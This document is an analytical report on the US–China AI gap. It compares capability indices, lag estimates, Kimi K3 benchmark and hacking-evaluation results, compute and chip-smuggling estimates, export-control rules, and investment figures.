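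A less political objection is that CAISI limited how long models could work by counting tokens rather than dollars. It allowed each model up to a million tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive, counting input tokens at a reduced rate. Tokens from Chinese models are usually much cheaper, so a dollar limit would let these models work longer or try more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that V4 Pro cost 4 cents per task on its index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Equal token limits are reasonable for finding out which model is more capable, but a customer with a fixed budget might see a smaller gap.

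### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works much like CAISI's method. Epoch estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, but uses overall scores on many benchmarks rather than results on single tasks. It then fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points, so zero has no special meaning, as with Elo.

Epoch AI's seven-month lag for China is an average over every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting differences of up to one point as ties. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model beat GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

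The four-month figure covers open-weight models from any country for the period from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Epoch AI found that the best of them were 8 points behind the best closed models on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The leading open-weight models in Epoch's data for those months were Chinese, so the figure in effect measures China's gap too.

The estimates of seven and four months do not show that China's lag shrank, because the two studies used different rules. In the later one, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of those calculations. This rule favors the open model. If the open model's actual score had to be higher, the lag would be six months instead of four. Epoch's earlier estimate for open models,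 covering early 2023 through October 2025, was an average lag of three months, so its own comparison shows a slight increase.

The same 8 points can therefore be almost any number of months, depending on the conversion.

| Way of converting 8 points | Months |
|---|---|
| Average lag, if an open model only has to be plausibly as good | 4 |
| Average lag, if its score has to be higher | 6 |
| Dividing by the frontier's recent growth of 14 points a year | 7 |
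| Time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are about 8 points apart | 8.5 |
| Dividing by the growth of 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step | 16 |

The first two rows differ because the scores are uncertain, usually by two or three points in either direction. A generous rule for ties can match a Chinese model with a later American release, possibly by several months. The frontier also advances in jumps, so a Chinese model that falls just short of a big American release is matched with the release before it.

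Epoch thinks its four-month figure is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

### The trend since DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI also published the scores of individual models as of September 1, 2026, which is enough to calculate the gap for any earlier date. For each date in this table, the lag is the time since an American model first scored higher than the best Chinese model then available.

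| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| September 1, 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3 (July version), 144.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| January 1, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| May 1, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| July 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
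| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Measured in points, the gap more than tripled in the 15 months after R1, then halved by September 2026, mostly because of Kimi K3. So there was good evidence in May that the United States was pulling away and in August that China was catching up. Over the whole period, the gap grew by about two points, which is within the uncertainty of the scores.

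The lag in months was longest in January 2026. By May it had fallen by three months, even though the gap in points had grown, because American models had improved so fast over the winter that they built the larger lead in less time.

The lag also grows by a day every day until the next good Chinese release. It was 4.4 months when K3 came out on July 16 and 5.9 months by September 1, though no American model set a new record in between. An evaluator who always tests Chinese models in their first week will report shorter lags than one who averages over every day.

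### Looking backward and looking forward

CAISI and Epoch both measure how long ago the United States had the AI capabilities that China has now. This backward-looking lag uses only known scores and dates. The forward-looking lag is how long China will take to match today's best American capabilities, and it depends on how fast Chinese models improve from here. People often assume the two lags are the same length.

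On Epoch's scale, China's best model was 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5 on September 1. Chinese models had gained about 12 points a year since DeepSeek-R1, and at that rate they would match Fable 5 in about five months. Progress was faster between Kimi K2.5 in January and K3 in July, at almost 20 points a year, and at that rate it would take about three months. If chip shortages or limits on distillation slowed progress to 6 points a year, it would take about ten months.

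Ahmed's estimate that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind is a forecast of the backward-looking lag at a later date. It could come true even if China matches Fable 5 within three months, because American models will have improved by then.

To know how long it has to prepare before models with a dangerous ability are freely available, a government needs the forward-looking lag. The backward-looking lag is a fair guide only if Chinese models improve about as fast as American models did at the same levels of capability.

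### Kimi K3

Depending on the test, Kimi K3 was the best model in the world in July 2026 or not even close.

Kimi K3 did best when people judged its work by looking at it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It tied with Sol in Arena's general text ranking.

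K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests of reasoning, knowledge, programming and office work. It scored 57, and the top three models were within three points of each other, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Results were similar on the benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose. scaling01 counted 35 of them, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

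The British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. Their main test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets toward taking control of the browser. The Decoder reports that the leading American models scored 76.2 percent on average, K3 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent. The American models gained full control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never did.

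In a second test, the models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. These success rates are rough because each model had only ten attempts, but K3 was also behind on the average step reached.

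These results cover only hacking, so they are not a good measure of K3's general ability. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The network test also stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, which may have hurt K3 more than models that get further with fewer tokens.

The testers also switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, which block many hacking requests. The test therefore compared what each country's companies can build, not what an ordinary user can get. K3 never refused to develop an attack, so for someone without special access it could be more useful for hacking than a stronger American model that blocks the request.

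Hacking had not always been such a weak area for Chinese models. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier, while GLM-5.2's general ability was six months behind. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on simulated networks and on short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the hacking gap between open and closed models had shrunk in 2026. But the comparison was with American models from the previous winter. Those released in the following months were much better at writing working attacks, and K3 had to compete with them.

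Epoch's broader index is probably the best single guide to K3's capability. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, so K3 was a little over four months behind at release. This is close to the five months scaling01 had estimated from partial results. Under Epoch's more generous rule for ties, K3 would probably count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, which was the best model until April 23, so the lag would be just under three months. Neither result supports the claim that the gap was down to a few weeks.

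K3 was also slow, taking nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase. It cost more to run than Opus 4.8 there, but less on the Intelligence Index as a whole, at $0.94 per task compared with $1.80.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the changing index

According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Moonshot made October's Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training rather than by training a new model from scratch.

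The update made a large difference on some tests. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro's Elo rating on GDPval-AA, which covers realistic work tasks, was 1,846, 312 points higher than K3's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons with K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming work done through text commands, Moonshot measured 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 percent for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers' own results deserve some suspicion, but Artificial Analysis ran the same test itself and got 67 percent for K3.1 Pro, the highest score it had recorded.

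K3.1 Pro's 55 points on the full Artificial Analysis index also put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Willison lists at 53 each. This was the closest any Chinese model had come to the top in these evaluations, which included realistic work as well as exam questions.

The lead on this index then grew sixfold in about six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Top American model | Leading Kimi model | Gap in points |
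|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| Mid-July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| October 23 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| Early December | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The rows can't be read as a trend because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index. GPT-5.5 had 60 points in April, but K3 ranked above it in July with 57. GPT-5.6 Sol had 59 in July, while the newer GPT-6 Astra had 53 in October. The firm evidently made the index harder at least twice before the revision at the end of October that lowered K3.1 Pro's score by eight points.

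Replacing outdated tests is sensible, but harder tests can widen the measured gap on their own, as CAISI's results for V4 showed. If Chinese models are weakest on new and difficult tasks, each revision will probably lower their standing at first, and they will then seem to catch up as developers learn what scores well on the new tests.

Part of the change by December was real, because Fable 5.2 was a stronger model, but other reports from that time are hard to reconcile with these scores. On December 4, EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro only 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, though it may have used a different version or a different set of leaders. It also reported that, on the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, which would be a backward-looking lag of three months.

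### How unreleased models change the gap

All these lags are measured from the day the public could use a model, but companies often have a model for some time before that. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in July, the measured lag is three months, even though the Chinese company finished its model six months after the American one.

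For example, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but released it on April 16, 2025. Epoch AI counts from the release, and found that no Chinese model had passed o3 by the end of 2025. That put China at least eight months behind by release date and more than twelve by announcement date. The released version differed from the announced one, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller.

A company may also never release its best model to everyone. CAISI's July report includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. The middle column here shows the better of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the report's two publicly available American models.

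| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Best public American model tested | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75% | 87% | 90% |

Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead on ExploitBench, from 19 points to 36. It hardly changes the lead in software engineering, and GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the other hacking test. The effect of unreleased models on the gap therefore varies by area. It is probably largest in areas such as hacking, where companies hold models back because of what they can do.

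Chinese companies also have models that outsiders haven't seen, and they may test a model for weeks or months before releasing it. Release dates therefore misstate the gap by the difference between the two countries' delays. If American companies wait three months on average and Chinese companies wait one, China's lag in what it can build is two months longer than its lag in what it releases. Outsiders know little about either delay. METR got benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models, but no outside evaluator has published comparable scores from inside a Chinese company.

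## Comparing computing power and investment

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, according to the best estimates. Neither country publishes a reliable total, so analysts estimate it from sales figures, customs records and satellite photographs.

### Estimating a country's compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents because AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be a useful comparison. To convert a chip, analysts divide the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

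Official Chinese figures use other units. According to Hanso (2025), Beijing's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops at 32-bit precision (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). An H100 does about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. Anyone who mistook the target for an 8-bit figure would get only 150,000, because the same chip does almost 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. The target also isn't limited to AI chips.

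Most chipmakers don't disclose how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how to estimate the number from revenue. AMD, for example, earned just over $5 billion from AI chips in 2024, and its main model cost between $10,000 and $15,000. Dividing revenue by price gives 330,000 to 500,000 chips. The full estimate also allows for AMD's other models.

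Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, doesn't provide enough information for this method, so You and colleagues rely on outside estimates for its two main chips, the 910B and the newer 910C. The research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein and the US Commerce Department gave widely different estimates for 2025. The last column of the table shows each estimate converted using Epoch's rates.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B chips | 910C chips | H100-equivalents |
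|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | About 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | About 390,000 |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 of both together | | At most 150,000 |
| Epoch's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch's 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000 excludes two of the three outside estimates. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, but Bernstein's figure is harder to dismiss, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval.

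Satellite photographs can be used to check individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Moving fan blades leave colored streaks in satellite images, which helped show when each building had started running. By August 2026 the site had about 170 megawatts of power for its computers and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

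Estimating a data center's computing power from its electrical power requires knowing which chips it uses. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and a data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips, so Horinger's 170 megawatts could run about 120,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed that Horinger had H100s would overstate its computing power by about half.

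### The American and Chinese shares

Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the world's total AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. That figure is already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If the installed total has grown at the same pace, it was probably above 40 million by late 2026.

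The shares change more slowly than the total.

| What the estimate covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips sold since 2022 ended up | 72% | About 10% |
| Known large clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips by owner | At least 71% | About 11%, measured by power |

The first row is from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, including the chips China makes itself. It is probably the best single comparison. Applied to Stanford's total, it gives the United States about 12.3 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.7 million.

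The second row uses a list of individual computing clusters, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes. Such lists depend on what companies disclose, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The lists also include clusters that are only planned. This may be why TRG Datacenters' ranking from the same data, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, credited the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford's total for the whole world.

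In the last row, the American figure includes only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI found that these five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the full American share must be higher. The Chinese figure is from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Measuring by electrical power probably raises China's share, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computing power.

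Smuggling is the largest known source of error. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for almost 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The researchers guessed, partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators catch about a quarter of the trade.

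The same report implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. It also puts 660,000 at about 3 percent of the world total, which implies about 22 million rather than Stanford's 17.1 million. The table shows China's share using both totals. Smuggled chips don't change the world total, because the manufacturers' sales already include them.

| H100-equivalents smuggled | China's total | Share of 17.1 million | Share of 22 million |
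|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 7% | 5% |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 9% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 11% | 8% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 16% | 13% |

China's share of computing power at the end of 2025 could have been anywhere from about 7 to 16 percent. Customs data may capture some of the smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Even by the highest estimate of China's share, the United States had more than four times as much computing power.

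### Location, ownership and use

A chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and work for a developer from a third.

| Chips | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips at Horinger, used by a Chinese developer | China | China | China |
| Chips in Malaysia that belong to a Chinese company's subsidiary | Malaysia | China | China |
| Chips in Malaysia that an American cloud company rents to a Chinese developer | Malaysia | United States | China |

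The last column matters most for training new models, but no one has a good estimate of it. Epoch's smuggling figures don't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and its ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's. Chinese developers therefore have more compute than these national totals show.

Chinese companies may also have acquired advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell models, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government said in guidance issued in May that such purchases had required a license since 2023. The number of any chips acquired this way is unknown.

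The American total needs a correction too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute goes to companies other than the leading developers. Meta and Google use a lot of their compute to choose advertisements and recommend content. The national ratio is seven to one, but the ratio between leading developers such as Anthropic and Moonshot could be higher or lower.

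Still, a single American company can have as much compute as a large part of China's AI industry. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total. Horinger has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee data center that SpaceX acquired with xAI. That implies Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as China had obtained legally by the end of 2025.

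### The rule on remote access

Renting American chips abroad used to be legal for most Chinese companies. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that its regulations did not cover cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not import.

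Nvidia began to limit overseas cloud GPU rentals to Chinese customers before the US government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on November 19, is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on physical shipments.

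Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked data centers.

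Data centers that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

Chinese developers expect long delays in releasing new models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Better protection against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new rule could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

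These are anonymous forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes that it loses all its overseas computing power. BIS could still grant licenses. But longer intervals between releases would increase China's average lag even if its new models were as competitive as before. If a developer's models are always four months behind when they come out and it releases one every six months, its lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. With one release a year, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps between releases.

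Data center operators in Asia seem to expect less Chinese demand. The Business Times reports that they were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7 percent since the end of October.

The rule does not affect chips that are already in China. Washington also relaxed one restriction in January 2026, and now considers exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case instead of generally refusing them. CFR, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because an H200 has the same processing power as an H100, three million would also exceed China's entire stock at the end of 2025. American policy on chip sales could therefore change the ratio of computing power between the two countries more than anything Huawei does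 in the next two years.

Huawei is a long way from replacing foreign chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 without access to foreign memory. The main obstacle is the limited supply of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

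### Compute used to train a model

For models whose developers publish the details, training compute is easy to estimate. Each token requires about six arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses to process it, so the total is roughly

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Meta used more than eleven times as much compute to train its largest Llama 3.1 model as DeepSeek used to train V3, which came out five months later, in December 2024. Even so, V3 did at least as well on most of the tests DeepSeek published. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Llama model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

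Comparisons are much less certain for the newest closed models. Stanford HAI found that American models used more training compute than Chinese ones, but it couldn't fully confirm this because American developers don't report their figures. In the Epoch data that Stanford charts, xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than 30 times the roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both figures are estimates from 2025 and could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

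When analysts don't know a model's size or hardware, they sometimes estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. They can't then use those estimates to show that extra compute made the model better, because the estimates are based on the scores.

### Private investment and what it leaves out

According to Stanford's 2026 report, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into those in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out state funds, which are important in China, and what large companies in both countries spend from their own profits.

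The amounts left out are large. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their launch in 2024 and their ban the following spring. That is more than all the private investment Stanford counted in China in 2025. The Horinger data center cost about $6.4 billion, roughly half of Stanford's total.

The corporate plans that Chan described to Congress can be roughly compared on an annual basis. Alibaba's $53 billion over three years averages about $17.7 billion a year, while the four American companies' plans total $650 billion for 2026.

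| Billions of dollars per year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 |
| With Alibaba's planned spending | 285.9 | 30.1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| With the four American companies' plans too | 935.9 | 30.1 | 31 to 1 |

The 9.5 to 1 ratio understates the American lead because it includes corporate spending only for China. The 31 to 1 ratio overstates it, since it includes four American companies but only one Chinese company, and no state money. That ratio also mixes different years and counts some dollars twice. When investors fund OpenAI and OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing power, the same money can help pay for Microsoft's data centers.

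China would need another $64 billion a year from its other technology companies and the state to bring the 23-to-1 ratio down to 10 to 1. That is quite possible, so 23 to 1 probably overstates the American lead in total spending, though a 10-to-1 lead would still be very large.

Chinese buyers also get less computing power for their money. The $18 billion of H20s amounted to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or $82,000 each, while an H100 costs more than $20,000, according to You and colleagues. The H20 is better value for serving users than this comparison suggests, because it has fast memory, which the H100-equivalent measure doesn't count. Chinese engineers' lower salaries may also offset some of the difference.

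### Can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in computing power. If the United States has 7.2 times as much compute and both countries' totals grow about 2.6 times a year, China has as much compute now as the United States had two years ago. By most estimates, though, its models are four to eight months behind. Chinese developers must be getting more from each chip, learning from American models, or both.

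The best-known evidence for efficiency is DeepSeek's statement that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.8 million hours of chip time by a rental price of $2 an hour, leaving out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. The figure shows that a final run can be cheap once a developer knows what to do, but finding that out may take many times as much compute.

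More recently, Zhipu claimed that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matched models with 2 to 3 trillion. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to be used for training models as well as running them. Meituan, the food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

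Efficient methods help China catch up only if American companies don't use them too. Suppose China has 10 units of compute and the United States has 72. If a Chinese developer invents a method that triples what each chip can do, China has the equivalent of 30 units, and the American lead shrinks from 7.2 times to 2.4 times. Once American companies adopt the method, they have the equivalent of 216 units, and the lead is 7.2 times again. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies, which share fewer of their own, can copy them fairly quickly.

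A shortage of chips is harder to work around when a model has many users. A more efficient model needs less compute for each answer, but its lower price also attracts more use. Moonshot ran short of capacity soon after launching Kimi K3.

DeepSeek is trying to solve this problem with Chinese chips. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no plans to train models on them. At Epoch's conversion rate, the chips would add about 78,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as Horinger has now. That figure may understate their usefulness, because serving users depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. When Epoch AI took these into account, it found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while processing power had grown 2.6 times.

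Open weights also reduce the shortage because data centers abroad can run Chinese models, but those data centers then keep most of what users pay. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have much less money to spend on chips.

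## Why the measures disagree and what each can predict

China leads on half of the measures in this table, and the United States leads on the other half.

| Measure | Leader | United States | China | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers, by workplace | China | 34% | 41% | 2025 |
| AI papers | China | 7.3% | 17.8% | 2024 |
| AI patents granted | China | 12.1% | 74.2% | 2024 |
| Downloads of newer open-weight models | China | 15.8% | 17.1% | 2024–2025 |
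| Tokens on OpenRouter | China | 9–42% | At least 58% | December 2026 |
| 100 most-cited AI papers | United States | 46 | 41 | 2024 |
| Notable models | United States | 59 | 35 | 2025 |
| Best public model on Epoch's index | United States | 162.5 | 157.3 | September 2026 |
| Compute, as a share of chips sold since 2022 | United States | 72% | About 10% | 2025 |
| Private investment | United States | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 |

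The tie is meaningless because it depends on which measures are counted. Adding GitHub stars would put the United States ahead six to five, and also adding derivative models would restore the tie.

### Where the disagreements come from

Some of these measures count inputs to AI and others count outputs, and the two aren't proportional. The American lead is far larger in investment and compute than in notable models, and the best American model is only months ahead. One reason is that each new generation of models needs more compute for smaller gains, as Luong notes. If every tenfold increase in training compute added 10 points to a model's score, a country with seven times as much compute would lead by between 8 and 9 points, and doubling its advantage to 14 times would add only 3 more.

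The measures also describe different times. Many of the patents granted in 2024 come from applications filed years earlier, while the token count is from this month. Inputs also differ in how long they take to affect models. A chip installed this winter can help train a model by next summer, but a student who published at NeurIPS in 2025 might not lead a research team until 2030. China's lead in researchers could be an early sign of better Chinese models in the 2030s, even though American models are better now.

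The measures also disagree because totals and averages describe a whole industry, while frontier comparisons use only its best model. In August 2026 the American think tank RAND compared models' prices with their scores on an outside intelligence index. Chinese open-weight models mostly scored between 48 and 54, and closed American ones between 48 and 60, according to an abridged translation in the Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng (文化纵横). For many programming tasks, a Chinese model performed similarly at a fifth to a quarter of the price. The American lead was in the top six points, which matter a great deal to only some customers.

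Openness affects most of the measures, but not always in China's favor. Download counts leave out closed models, which makes the United States look weaker. Usage figures may miss much of the American use of Chinese open-weight models, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found hard to track. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that when surveys do capture this use, an American company that runs its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen counts toward American adoption of AI.

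### Two countries, several races

The measures might also disagree because the two countries want different things from AI, in which case "ahead" has no single meaning. Kyle Chan made this argument briefly in a piece Brookings published in March 2026, and more fully to Congress the following month.

Chan says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government services, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people. China's AI industry therefore concentrates on making models efficient, getting people to adopt them and putting AI into machines. China is especially well suited to putting AI into machines because robot makers use many of the same suppliers as makers of electric cars, phones and batteries. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000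 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. Chan accepts that if only compute and AGI mattered, "the United States would hold the decisive advantage."

Luong's paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission explains how open models and industry could strengthen each other. Free models make it cheap to use AI in factories, warehouses and robots. This produces data that developers can't collect from the internet but can use to improve models for similar work. Beijing encourages companies to collect such data by letting them record it as an asset on their balance sheets. American export controls restrict the chips used to train frontier models, but they don't stop factories from collecting data. Luong says only that this data "may compound" into an advantage. That caution seems right, because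 a lot depends on whether companies share the data and whether it is useful outside the factory that produced it.

According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that widespread use will matter more.

RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China* (2026) offers a way to check whether the two industries differ. Zhou (2026) reproduces its English text in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. RAND collected 26,629 candidate firms from databases of careers, papers and patents and from lists of AI companies, then kept the 743 American and 438 Chinese firms for which it found direct evidence that they develop AI themselves. It used an AI search agent to look up what each one does, not a questionnaire as Zhou's title might suggest.

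The shares in this table come from Wenhua Zongheng, except those for humanoid robots, which come from Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026). The last two columns are these shares multiplied by the number of firms in each country.

| | Share of US firms | Share of Chinese firms | US firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop general-purpose models | 19% | 19% | 141 | 83 |
| Sell only software | 61% | 26% | 453 | 114 |
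| Health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Transportation | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 53 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |

The shares support Chan's view that Chinese companies concentrate on the physical world. But RAND found far more American AI developers overall, so the two countries have nearly the same number of firms in manufacturing, transportation and energy. Humanoid robots are the only field where China has several times as many. A count of firms gives the carmaker BYD the same weight as a startup with ten employees, so it can't show which country does more of this work.

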